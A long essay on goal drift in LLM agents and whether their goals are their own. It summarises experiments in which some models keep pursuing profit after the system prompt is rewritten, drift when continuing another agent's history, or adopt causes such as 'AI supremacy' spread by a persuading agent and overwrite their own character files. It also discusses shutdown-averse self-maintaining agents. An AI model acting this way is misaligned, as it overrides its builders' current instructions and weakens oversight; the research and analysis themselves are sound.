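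In another test, the agent had to pursue profit first, as a means to the emissions goal, and then return to that goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, even after 64 quarters. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Arike and colleagues count all of this as drift because the behaviour departs from the system prompt. But the aim here lasts too long, since the agent carries on as before despite an instruction to change.

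Newer models drift much less under pressure alone. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the 30-quarter test with the profit goal and a more explicit prompt. GPT-4o-mini drifted, but GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other newer models showed essentially no drift. They had trouble, though, when their context contained a record of somebody pursuing the wrong goal.

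### Losing the instruction

Context length by itself explains little of the drift in Arike and colleagues' simulation. They replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length, made up of one repeated token. The system prompt was just as far back, but the agents drifted much less, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which still failed to sell its old stocks.

An instruction can also disappear. When a context gets too long, many scaffolds *compact* it by replacing older text with a summary. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) identifies compaction as one mechanism of goal drift. If a user says on the first day that the agent must never email customers, and the summary leaves this out, later calls can't take it into account.

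But agents can also act on an outdated fact or constraint when the current version is in the prompt, which *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) calls "state drift". Better retrieval can't fix this. *The Horizon Gap* also discusses Vending-Bench, a test where agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Every model had some runs where it got stuck in a loop and rarely recovered, and these failures had no clear link to the context window filling up.

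### Copying past behaviour

A context full of one kind of action may lead the model to continue the pattern. To test this, Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agent had done in the profit-seeking phase with a repeated meaningless sentence. Drift scores rose with the number of repetitions. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, since most of the correlations with the original drift scores were not statistically significant. The test also uses a loose definition of drift, because an agent that repeats nonsense gets the maximum score without adopting another aim.

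Menon and colleagues used a more realistic record, a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted away from the profit goal, and had other models continue it for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal in their own runs, generally drifted further from the point where they took over. Models that reason before they answer drifted less, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the goal consistently. The size of the effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room where the agents had to put insured patients first, only Qwen3-235B drifted notably after taking over.

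Some of this drift reflects an unclear prompt. GPT-5-mini reliably kept to its goal only when the system prompt stated that the budget included stocks the agent already held. In a longer version of the switching test, most models identified the current goal and put new money into the right stocks, but failed to sell the inherited stocks that served the previous goal.

The most useful test for tracing where an aim comes from used each model's own history. Menon and colleagues had an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote the system prompt to make the goal minimizing emissions. They left the agent's record in the context and sent no message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons first usually switched. Hardly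 any runs fell between switching and continuing to seek profit.

So for some models, 15 quarters of past behaviour outweighed the builder's current instruction. But the history wasn't the only influence, because the agents also received messages urging them to seek profit after the change. Running the test without those messages would show whether the history is enough on its own.

### Taking over other agents' aims

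A model that continues GPT-4o-mini's run receives another agent's behaviour as if it were its own past. Aims can also pass between agents openly, through persuasion. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) put six agents on a shared coding project. One agent, which could only send messages, had a system prompt that promoted a cause. The researchers had used another model to refine this prompt over many rounds until it spread well, so these aims did not arise spontaneously.

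When the cause was whale welfare, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 began writing software to translate whale calls and recorded the project in their memory files. A cause of AI supremacy also spread among agents on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. A brief warning in the system prompt made agents almost immune. Agents with no existing task or identity were more susceptible. This matters for any loop that leaves the agent to find its own work.

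In a second experiment, agents met in pairs and then lost their context, so an idea could survive only in files. Some ideas kept spreading through ten such meetings while their content changed. One chain began with the aim of American dominance, justified by the agents' dependence on American technology. Later agents had lost that aim and instead passed on a concern for the stability of the computers they ran on.

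A group of agents may also hold on to an idea after its source is gone. In *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) found that a consensus among agents was far harder to remove than to establish. They studied beliefs, though, and aims might behave differently.

### Agents that wake on a schedule

Some people now run agents that can keep their own files for months. OpenClaw, a popular open-source scaffold, stores much of what guides an agent in plain text files. By default, it wakes the agent about every 30 minutes with a "heartbeat", a prompt to read and follow the file HEARTBEAT.md.

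OpenClaw's standard instructions, headed "Be Proactive", list things for the agent to check a few times a day: urgent emails, the calendar for the next 24 to 48 hours, social media mentions, and the weather if the user might go out. OpenClaw also lets the agent edit HEARTBEAT.md to add a short checklist or reminders. The *HEARTBEAT.md template* contains only comments, and OpenClaw makes no heartbeat calls while the file contains nothing else.

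Suppose the user adds a daily inbox check, and the agent finds an email from a landlord who promises an answer soon. The agent adds "look for the landlord's reply" to the file. The scaffold will show the model that line up to 48 times a day until somebody removes it. The builders wrote the schedule and let the agent edit the file, the user asked for the inbox check, and the agent wrote the reminder.

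OpenClaw also has a process called "dreaming", which is off by default and runs every night at 3:00 once a user turns it on. A "light" phase sorts recent notes and conversations, a "REM" phase looks for recurring themes, and a "deep" phase scores the candidates and writes the best to MEMORY.md, the long-term memory file. The light phase also reads a record of what the agent has recently recalled. If frequent recall raises a note's score, an aim the agent already keeps returning to is more likely to be written to long-term memory.

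In OpenClaw, the closest thing to a standing objective is SOUL.md, a file that describes the agent's character and comes with default text. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that the agent doesn't choose whether to read it, because the scaffold or another instruction file brings it into the context. The experiment with pairs of agents used a small scaffold modelled on OpenClaw, in which SOUL.md is part of the system prompt and the agent can overwrite it. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Flash often agreed to replace the whole file with text from another agent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 was reluctant and usually put the new ideas in separate files. Whether an agent in such a scaffold rewrites its standing objective therefore depends a lot on the model.

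Anthropic's "dreaming" feature for Claude Managed Agents also revises stored memories. It is a research preview, and developers have to request access. At one customer, a writing agent's drafts have to pass a check against the company's editorial principles, which Anthropic says the system takes from memory. If dreaming revised those entries, it would change the standard the agent's work has to meet.

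### Telling a lasting aim from repeated text

If an agent writes once that it wants to study ants, that is weak evidence that it has a goal. The evidence is much stronger if the agent is still studying ants a month later and has returned to them after interruptions. Similarly, Isabella's interest in literature would have been more convincing if she had kept organizing Shakespeare readings for weeks after her neighbours stopped suggesting them.

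Builders can easily make an aim persist. If they write "You love ants" in the system prompt, the scaffold will include it in every call, and the agent's interest may last exactly as long as the sentence stays there. Someone who sees only the agent's behaviour couldn't tell this interest from an aim that grew out of the agent's history.

To find out what sustains an aim, a researcher could make several copies of the agent and remove something different from each. Here are the expected results for Ruth's dahlias if a single source sustains the aim and her starting description includes "Ruth loves her dahlias":

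| What sustains the aim | Remove the builder's phrase | Remove the stored aim | Remove the stored aim and all records of acting on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder's phrase | Aim fades | Aim returns | Aim returns |
| The stored aim | Aim continues | Aim fades | Aim fades |
| Records of past actions | Aim continues | Aim returns | Aim fades |
| The model's training | Aim continues | Aim returns | Aim returns |

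Deleting only the stored aim would not distinguish between three of the four explanations, because they predict the same result. The researcher would also have to undo the changes to the world, as with Voyager's raw iron, in this case by resetting the garden.

As in the library example, a change made late in the week can show what keeps the aim going but not how it began. To find out whether the builder's phrase started it, the researcher would have to run new agents with and without the phrase from the first day.

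Menon and colleagues came close to removing the builder's phrase when they rewrote the system prompt, and Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the old aim. However, that aim was profit, which the researchers had assigned. To find out whether a generated goal can outlast the text that first prompted it, researchers could give an agent a broad standing objective, let it run until it settles on a project nobody assigned, and then rewrite the prompt.

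## Whether these are goals, and whether they are the agent's own

If researchers ran that experiment and the agent's project survived the change of prompt, they would know what keeps the agent working on it. Someone could still object that a program has no goals, only stored text that steers it, or that its goals belong to the people who built it. Answering one objection wouldn't answer the other. For example, a conscript marching to the front has the goal of getting there, but that goal may not be his own.

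### The case that language agents have desires

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that agents like the residents of Smallville have beliefs and desires. They go through the main theories of desire, without defending any one of them, and find that most imply that these agents have desires.

According to *dispositionalism*, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Isabella prepares for her Valentine's Day party as one would expect of someone who wants one. According to *interpretationism*, the view of Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a being has desires if its behaviour makes sense as that of a rational agent with those desires. Isabella's many conversations that day make sense if she wants the party, and little else would connect them.

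*Representationalism* requires a state inside the agent that stands for the desired thing and has the right effects. In Jerry Fodor's version, the state must have a meaning and causal powers, and the common-sense generalizations about beliefs and desires must be largely true of it. Isabella's plan is an English sentence in her memory stream, and when the scaffold puts it into a prompt, it changes what she does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that such an agent has a language of thought, and that the language is English.

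Other theories treat a desire as a disposition to feel pleasure, so an agent without conscious experience has none. *Psychofunctionalism* defines desire by its role in human psychology, which works very differently from a scaffold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that these views may exclude language agents, but regard the claim that desire requires consciousness as a minority position.

Their evidence from Smallville is somewhat weaker than they suggest. They write that Isabella met every resident and invited them all, but she invited 12 of the other 24. A disposition also covers what an agent would do in other circumstances, and one successful party is little evidence of that. A researcher could test this by locking the café on the afternoon of the party and seeing whether Isabella moves the party to the bar. If she kept decorating the locked café, it would be hard to maintain that she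 wanted a party.

Perrier and Bennett (2025), in *Position*, doubt that language agents would do well on tests like this. They argue that the agents inherit the faults of the underlying models, such as making up facts and being susceptible to manipulation by users, and so can't sustain coherent goals as normal agents do. Even if much of this is right, we can still attribute goals to the agents by degrees. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) proposes that a system has agency to the extent that describing it in terms of beliefs and goals is useful, and suggests that we should be readier to describe it that way when it adapts to many different environments.

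This standard rules some things out. In the potion game, "it picks the first item" predicts Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices at least as well as "it wants that potion", and a person who wanted the potion would presumably have tried harder to find the recipe. By contrast, describing the goal of the Pokémon agent that trains Pikachu to level 10 is by far the shortest way to predict what it will do after a reset.

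But a useful description may still be false. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) makes the more cautious claim that such a description's usefulness is good *evidence* of real agency. This evidence can be outweighed, for instance by learning how the behaviour comes about.

### The novelist and the character

Park and colleagues sensibly caution that their verbs for what the agents do don't imply genuine agency, but they don't argue that the agents lack it. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) comes closer to an argument. It says that philosophers commonly explain an action by the agent's beliefs, desires and reasons, and that AI agents are not known to have mental states of the traditional kind, which suggests that they lack genuine agency. But agents that are not known to have such states may still have them, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would also dispute the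 premise.

A more troubling objection draws on *Role Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023), which describes a chatbot as playing a character. The paper illustrates this with a game of twenty questions, in which the chatbot claims to have thought of an object and answers yes or no to each question. If the user regenerates the final answer, the chatbot may name a different object that fits the same replies. The model never settled on an object, though a person playing honestly would have. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala et al., 2026) likewise lists a failure to maintain stable hidden commitments among the weaknesses of current systems.

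This reading is natural for Smallville because its prompts are in the third person. "Here is Eddy's plan today in broad strokes" could be a line in a novel, and the model continues it as a novelist might. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the case of a novelist who gives her characters definite beliefs and desires and then works out, step by step, what each would do. If Isabella has desires, they need to explain why the novelist's characters don't.

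Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that nothing controlled the way a marionette is has mental states. However complicated a marionette's movements, we wouldn't say that it wants anything, because the explanation of every movement includes the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. They suggest that this excludes characters in novels. It also excludes companies, because when Microsoft sues Google, some lawyer files the papers while thinking about what Microsoft is doing.

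Isabella seems to pass this test, since no person thought about each thing she did. But she fails if gpt-3.5-turbo has beliefs about what she would do next and these beliefs explain her behaviour, because the model would then be her puppeteer. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to Isabella's cerebral cortex, so they could reply that it is part of her, and that being moved by one's own cortex doesn't make one a puppet. The comparison is rather loose, because the same model serves all 25 residents, though each prompt is built around one resident's memories.

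The role-play objection is strongest before the agent has stored an aim. When Szeider's o3 agent began its first cycle, nothing in its memory committed it to studying ants, and another sample from the model might have chosen bees. By cycle 8, most samples would have continued the project because of the agent's records. A stored aim is the kind of commitment that the chatbot playing twenty questions lacks, even if it is held in the scaffold's files and not in the model. Similarly, an actor might play a gardener for months and plant real tulips. He may not care about tulips, but we can't explain why they are in straight rows without mentioning what his character was trying to do.

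So the stored text serves some of the functions of a desire whether or not the model is playing a part. How many of those functions must it serve to count as a goal?

### Goals without desires

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2024 that many language agents are agents but probably have no desires. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of course slides from Sorbonne Université, presents his reasoning alongside that of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini.

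For Butlin, a system is an agent if its sensitivity to instrumental value can explain its outputs. It must change in response to information about its goals, becoming better at reaching them over several steps. A system whose designer programmed in all the right moves is not an agent in this sense. Butlin counts Smallville's residents as agents because they learn through memory and reflection, and Reflexion as an even clearer case because it is built to learn from failure. Yet people set Reflexion's task throughout, so it has less influence over its goals than the residents have over theirs.

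Butlin uses an example from Warren Quinn to show that a state can meet Fodor's conditions without being a desire. Radioman is in a state that makes him turn on every radio he sees. He doesn't want to hear music or news, and he sees nothing good about a radio being on. The state combines with his beliefs to cause behaviour, as Fodor's conditions require, yet it seems wrong to say that he has any reason to turn the radios on.

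Butlin thinks two things are missing. First, a desire must feed into *practical reasoning*, a process whose function is to find actions that serve one's aims. Training gave language models the function of predicting text, and whether they have also learned to reason practically is an open question about their inner workings. Second, desires must come from processes that tend to make them fit together. For example, we revise conflicting aims when they frustrate us, our activities create some interests and weaken others, and we suppress some desires after reflection. Smallville's residents fail this second condition because their designers fixed their goals, and they reflect on their memories, not their goals.

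This is mostly right about Smallville, though "fixed" is a little strong. Klaus picked up the goal of going to the party during the run, and an aim can drop out of the prompt when other memories score higher. But nothing in the design compares aims to check whether they fit together. Later systems come closer. The characters in Gong and colleagues' simulation take up new long projects after earlier ones fail, and an OpenClaw agent can edit the file that describes its character. A verdict on the 2023 design doesn't automatically apply to these systems, and it was never meant to be permanent. A report listed among Butlin's publications on PhilPeople describes "robustly agentic" AI as a realistic possibility in the near future.

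It is also debatable whether every desire needs such a history. Someone who wakes from an operation with a sudden craving for pickles really does want pickles, even though the craving didn't come from a process that makes desires coherent. But he also has a lifetime of other desires that compete with the craving. Perhaps Butlin's condition fits a whole set of desires better than each one individually.

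Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to Radioman with Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being *genuinely attracted* to it. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives there by reasoning from its basic goals, rather than through habit or addiction. By this test, an agent that buys low-carbon stocks because it has worked out that they serve its goal is attracted to buying them. Qwen3-235B, which went on buying for profit after its instructions had changed, may only have been acting out of habit. However, the test takes the basic goals for granted. We can use it to judge whether Isabella is attracted to hanging decorations, given that she wants a party, but not whether she is attracted to the party.

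The disagreement comes partly from different starting points. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, points out that philosophers have tended to start from human intentional action, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler kinds. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, start from a broad definition, the capacity to act on the world and on or with other agents, which Voyager easily meets. Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency* (2025), proposes replacing the yes-or-no question with a profile that includes how goal-directed and autonomous a system is, how well it plans, how much it can directly affect the world, and whether it acts for reasons. Reflexion could then rate fairly high for goal-directedness and low for autonomy.

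Many of these systems have goals in the sense that matters for tracing causes, because a representation of an outcome guides what the agent does and the agent adjusts its behaviour to reach that outcome. It is much less certain whether they have desires.

### The argument from origin

Nachkov and colleagues, who concluded that their agent only appeared to choose its goals, gave the system prompt and the implementation as the reason. Written out in full, an argument of this kind might go as follows:

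1. The builder's text, the model's training, the recorded history and the environment together explain every goal that the loop generates.
2. The agent chose none of these, except for the parts of its history that came from acting on earlier goals, and those goals have the same kind of explanation.
3. A goal is an agent's own only if its explanation doesn't lead back entirely to things the agent didn't choose.
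4. Therefore no generated goal is the agent's own.

The first two premises are hard to deny. Random draws also affect which goal comes up, but a random draw doesn't make a goal anyone's own. The argument depends on the third premise, which is too strong because it would mean that nobody has goals of their own. The woman who sails because her parents sailed chose neither her parents nor the harbour. She did choose to join a sailing club at sixteen, but because of a temperament and an upbringing that she hadn't chosen, so if the premise is true, sailing isn't her own goal either.

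Some philosophers have tried to keep the premise but exempt people from it. Roderick Chisholm held that a free action begins with something caused by the agent rather than by any earlier event. Harry Frankfurt replied, according to Pomona College course notes, that a rabbit might have this power too, and that nobody has a reason to care about being able to interrupt the natural order of causes. A more modest approach treats earlier causes as part of what an agent is. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) describe agents as systems whose history, repertoire of behaviour and environment shape their goals, and they consider Smallville's architecture part of a possible route to artificial agency.

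Defenders of the argument from origin can respond that the sailor's parents didn't design her. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), Alfred Mele describes two equally gifted philosophers. Ann works extremely hard because she has come to value the work. Beth values other things more, so her dean has her brainwashed overnight to give her Ann's values. Beth wakes up eager to write papers and, on reflection, is entirely happy to be this way. Most people feel that Ann's eagerness is her own and Beth's is not, although the two now think in the same way. Builders who write an aim into a prompt seem more like the dean than like the sailor's parents.

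In *Living without Free Will* (2001), Derk Pereboom uses manipulation cases to argue that people aren't morally responsible for their actions if earlier causes determine everything. He describes four versions of a man named Plum, who commits a murder for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control his reasoning directly. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a harsh upbringing made him selfish, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom argues that Plum isn't responsible in the first case and that no difference between one case and the next could make him responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth. This argument concerns moral responsibility, and a person might own a goal without deserving blame for it. But if the reasoning also applies to ownership, a language agent would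 lack goals of its own for the same reason that people do.

Anyone who uses the manipulation argument against language agents but not people has to say how manipulation differs from an upbringing. One possible difference is that the dean *intended* Beth to have those values, but the goals of language agents vary a great deal in how far anyone intended them. Smallville's researchers intended Isabella to plan a party. Voyager's builders wanted rare items but didn't pick which. Nobody intended o3 to invent a repellent for imaginary ants, and the *CompassPlay* researchers were dismayed when their model proposed renamed copies of a theorem. If a goal is disqualified because somebody designed it, the argument applies strongly to the party and hardly at all to the ant repellent. It would also imply that a model's unwanted quirks belong to it more than the abilities it was trained to have, which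 is an odd result.

The dean also bypassed Beth's ability to decide for herself what to value. This is a better contrast with an upbringing, but the contrast depends on what that ability involves.

### Endorsement

Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) looks for what makes a desire a person's own in how that person's desires relate to each other. A *first-order desire* is a desire to do something, and the one that moves a person to act is that person's will. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have a certain desire. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, without wanting to take the drug. A *second-order volition* is a second-order desire for a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act. Frankfurt calls a creature with no second-order volitions a *wanton*. Wantons can reason about how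 to get what they want, but they don't care which of their desires moves them to act.

An unwilling addict craves the drug but wants the craving not to move him. When he takes the drug, he can say that the force moving him is not his own. A wanton addict may have the same craving but has no view about it. A willing addict is delighted with his craving and would want to keep it. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug freely, even though he would have the craving whatever he thought of it.

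This last case is a fairly direct reply to the argument from origin. If an aim would be in the prompt regardless of what the agent "thinks" of it, the agent is at best in the position of the willing addict, who Frankfurt thinks can act freely. MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) lecture notes summarize his view that all the freedom we could want is compatible with determinism.

Reflection in Smallville produces descriptions such as "Klaus is dedicated to his research", but being dedicated to something differs from wanting to be. Reflexion's lessons concern how to complete the task, and Voyager's critic checks whether a task succeeded. None of these steps prompts the model for endorsement, which would mean considering whether the agent should be moved by its aim. An agent built this way looks like a wanton, though it may be quite clever.

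A builder could add such a step easily. Every evening, the scaffold might show the model Ruth's current aims and ask which of them she wants to keep. If the model keeps all of them every evening for a year, they may still have been endorsed, since the willing addict never rejects his craving either, and the sailor may never have doubted that he wanted to sail. But the step must be able to reject an aim. A researcher could test this by planting a bad aim in Ruth's memory, such as poisoning Omar's roses, alongside her wish to be a good neighbour. If the model keeps both, the step is approving aims without assessing them.

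Rejection isn't sufficient either. Isabella rarely said no, so an evening review on gpt-3.5-turbo might well have approved the poison. If the prompt hinted at a problem, the same model might reject good aims, much as the models in Zhang's revision experiments changed correct answers to wrong ones. The review would look more like endorsement if the model rejected the poison and kept the dahlias under several neutral wordings of the prompt. Even then, one could ask who endorsed the standard the model applied. The builders could add a second review to assess that standard, but it would need a standard of its own.

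Frankfurt's account of people faces the same regress, since a person can have desires about second-order desires, and so on upwards. According to the MIT notes, he thinks a person can end this by identifying *decisively* with a desire, so that the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels. It isn't clear what would correspond to this in a scaffold, where the levels end when the builders stop adding calls.

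Beth is a more serious problem for Frankfurt because she endorses her new values wholeheartedly, so by his test they are hers. He later accepted this consequence, but it fits poorly with his 1971 essay, where he writes that a person can feel a lack of freedom on realizing that the match between his will and his second-order volitions is "not his own doing but only a happy chance". The Pomona notes discuss this passage and raise the question of whether it matters how the match comes about.

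### History

Mele thinks history does matter, so two people who are exactly alike today can differ in whether a value is their own because they acquired it differently. Roughly, a value isn't your own if someone instilled it by bypassing your capacities for controlling your mental life, you didn't arrange this yourself, and you are practically unable to shed it. Beth's case meets all three conditions. If she could have shed the new values after a week's thought but had kept them anyway, there would be a better case for calling them hers.

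John Lin's case resembles Beth's. A Smallville user, speaking as his "inner voice", told him to run for mayor. John thought well of Sam Moore, and the directive replaced whatever his memories would have led him to do. Klaus's plan to go to the party is different, because Maria invited him, the invitation entered his memory, and the model used it as it does anything else residents tell each other.

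Isabella's party is harder to classify. The researchers put it into her first memories, so it came from outside as much as John's campaign did. But Isabella didn't exist before those memories, so she had no capacity to assess goals that the researchers could have bypassed. Parents and genes likewise supply a child's first values before the child can assess anything. If we still count those values as the child's own, we need some other reason to deny that the party is Isabella's own goal.

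One reason might be that children eventually become independent. MINT Lab's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, describes Firt's 2023 comparison between aligning a machine's values and educating a child. Children get moral guidance and then their independence, whereas we may never free machines from the values we gave them. In Mele's terms, the question is whether an agent can shed a value. An agent can't get rid of a line in its system prompt, which returns at every call however the agent's records develop, but it can delete a line from a file it is allowed to edit. On this account, the line in the file is a better candidate for becoming the agent's own, even if the two lines are identical.

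Training complicates this. The agent can't delete a preference in its parameters as it could delete a line of text, and it might also "decide" to keep a line because of how it was trained. People can't shed all of their values either. Practically no parent could stop caring about their children, and we don't normally think this makes the caring less theirs. For Mele, being unable to shed a value counts against ownership only in combination with how the value was acquired. It is unclear whether training bypasses a model's capacity to weigh its aims or creates that capacity. It may do some of both, because early training creates whatever capacity the model has, and later training may then change the model's aims without using it.

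### Norms from self-maintenance

Frankfurt and Mele both start with creatures that have desires, whereas Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), start with a bacterium. They want to explain how anything comes to have a goal without an observer assigning it one.

"Defining Agency" (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets three conditions for being an agent. The system must define its own boundary with the world (*individuality*), be the active source of what it does (*interactional asymmetry*), and regulate its activity by norms of its own (*normativity*). A bacterium produces the membrane and the chemical network it consists of, and if it stops, it falls apart. Sugar is therefore good for it and poison bad for it, whatever anyone thinks. When it swims towards sugar, it can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from its own make-up, whereas a planet can't fail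 to follow its orbit. The paper uses "norm" and "goal" interchangeably for cases as simple as the bacterium.

The second condition is the hardest to state, because a system and its surroundings always affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues write this as

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q.$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent, $E$ the state of the environment and $Q$ the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetric between agent and environment. The third applies only for some period $T$, during which the agent changes one of the conditions, $p$. For example, a diver on a cliff tenses her legs and so replaces solid ground with free fall. Someone who slips falls in the same way, but he doesn't change the condition by regulating his own movements.

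Their examples show how each condition can fail. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) later applied the same test to language models, and its answer is in the last row.

| System | Individual | Source of the activity | Norm of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
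| Language model | No | Partly | No |

A language model doesn't produce or repair itself, and it isn't obvious whether we should examine the parameters, the scaffold or the hardware. Its trainers set its standards by choosing the measure of error. It is only partly the source of its activity because it responds to prompts, though Barandiaran and Almendros grant that a scaffold helps by letting the model write part of what it will respond to next. They compare the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and guides his actions with notes and photographs.

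They also argue that a model never detects its own mistakes unless someone prompts it to look. This claim is out of date if current models check their own work unprompted, as the study of engineering agents suggested. But their main point doesn't depend on this, because a model that corrects its arithmetic still has nothing to lose by getting it wrong.

The 2009 definition requires a network of processes in which each depends on some other and would run down without the network. The processes may be habits as well as chemical reactions, so the definition doesn't require life. Ruth's aim for her dahlias comes close to meeting it, since the loop renews the aim each time she acts on it. If she stopped gardening, newer memories would gradually outrank the old ones, and the aim might fade. One could describe the aim as a habit that keeps itself going, and Barandiaran and Almendros think human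 identity rests on a mesh of such habits.

However, the loop sustains Ruth's aim but does not sustain Ruth herself. If she stops planning around dahlias, the scaffold will run her just as well with another hobby, and it keeps her old records whether or not she uses them. Builders could make an agent's survival depend on what it does, but that may not be enough. For Barandiaran and colleagues, the norm and the effort to meet it must both come from within the agent. In the simulated societies that Fortune described, the survival of the GPT-5-mini agents did depend on what they did, but the simulation's rules imposed that condition, and the agents did little to survive.

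Many people will find this account too demanding, or think it is about something else. It would be strange if a novelist's wish to finish her book were her own only because it helps hold her together. Barandiaran and Almendros accept roughly this consequence, since they trace a task's goal to interests and plans that ultimately preserve a person's identity. If identity can include being a novelist, the requirement is easier for people to meet, and it may also be easier for an agent with months of records.

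### Voyager mines a diamond

The accounts disagree most clearly when applied to one goal. In Voyager's third run, the agent made a diamond sword, so it presumably found diamonds first. Suppose GPT-4 proposes "Mine 1 diamond" after the agent has made an iron pickaxe. The request for rare resources comes from the builders' prompt, the information that diamonds are rare comes from GPT-4's training, and the pickaxe comes from the agent's earlier tasks. The agent then looks for a diamond and rewrites its program when an attempt fails, so it has the goal in at least the thin sense.

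Voyager seems to be a wanton by Frankfurt's test, because it pursues the diamond without any stage at which it could wish to be moved by something else. But its prompt also includes the rule that tasks should be novel and interesting, and a preference about which goals to act on is second-order in form. Frankfurt can't object that the builders wrote the rule, because he doesn't require a desire to have any particular origin. He could object that the preference isn't Voyager's, because GPT-4 applies the rule to the next task as it would apply a rule about punctuation, and nothing the system does amounts to endorsing it. That seems the better reading. If so, finding a second-order rule in an agent's prompt doesn't settle whether the agent endorses anything.

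Mele's account treats the task and the standing objective differently. The system chose the diamond task in its ordinary way and can shed it, since it moves on after four failures, but it can't shed the aim of discovering diverse things, which returns with every call to the curriculum. If a researcher had instead paused the run and replaced GPT-4's proposal to mine more iron with "Mine 1 diamond", the two runs could be identical from then on. Mele would still have a reason to treat them differently, because the researcher bypassed the system's way of choosing. Frankfurt's account gives no such reason, because the agent's present attitudes are the same in both runs.

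Barandiaran and colleagues would deny ownership in both runs. Voyager doesn't need diamonds to continue existing, and it comes back with its inventory even if it falls into lava while looking for them. "Cook 1 mutton", when the hunger bar is low, looks more promising because it helps keep the character alive, but the character's death has very little effect on the system, and the character needs food only because Minecraft's programmers decided that it should.

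| Account | Is the diamond Voyager's own goal? | A change that might alter the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt) | Probably not, because it takes no stance on its aims | A review step that can reject an aim for good reasons |
| History (Mele) | The task has some claim, the standing objective less | Letting the agent revise its standing objective |
| Self-maintenance (Barandiaran and colleagues) | No, because nothing depends on it for the system itself | A system that sustains itself through what it does |

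A builder could make the first two changes in an afternoon, but whether the new step counted as endorsement would still depend on how the model used it. The third change would require a very different kind of machine. It would also give people a new reason to worry about the machine's goals, because an agent whose norms come from keeping itself going has something to lose when it is switched off.
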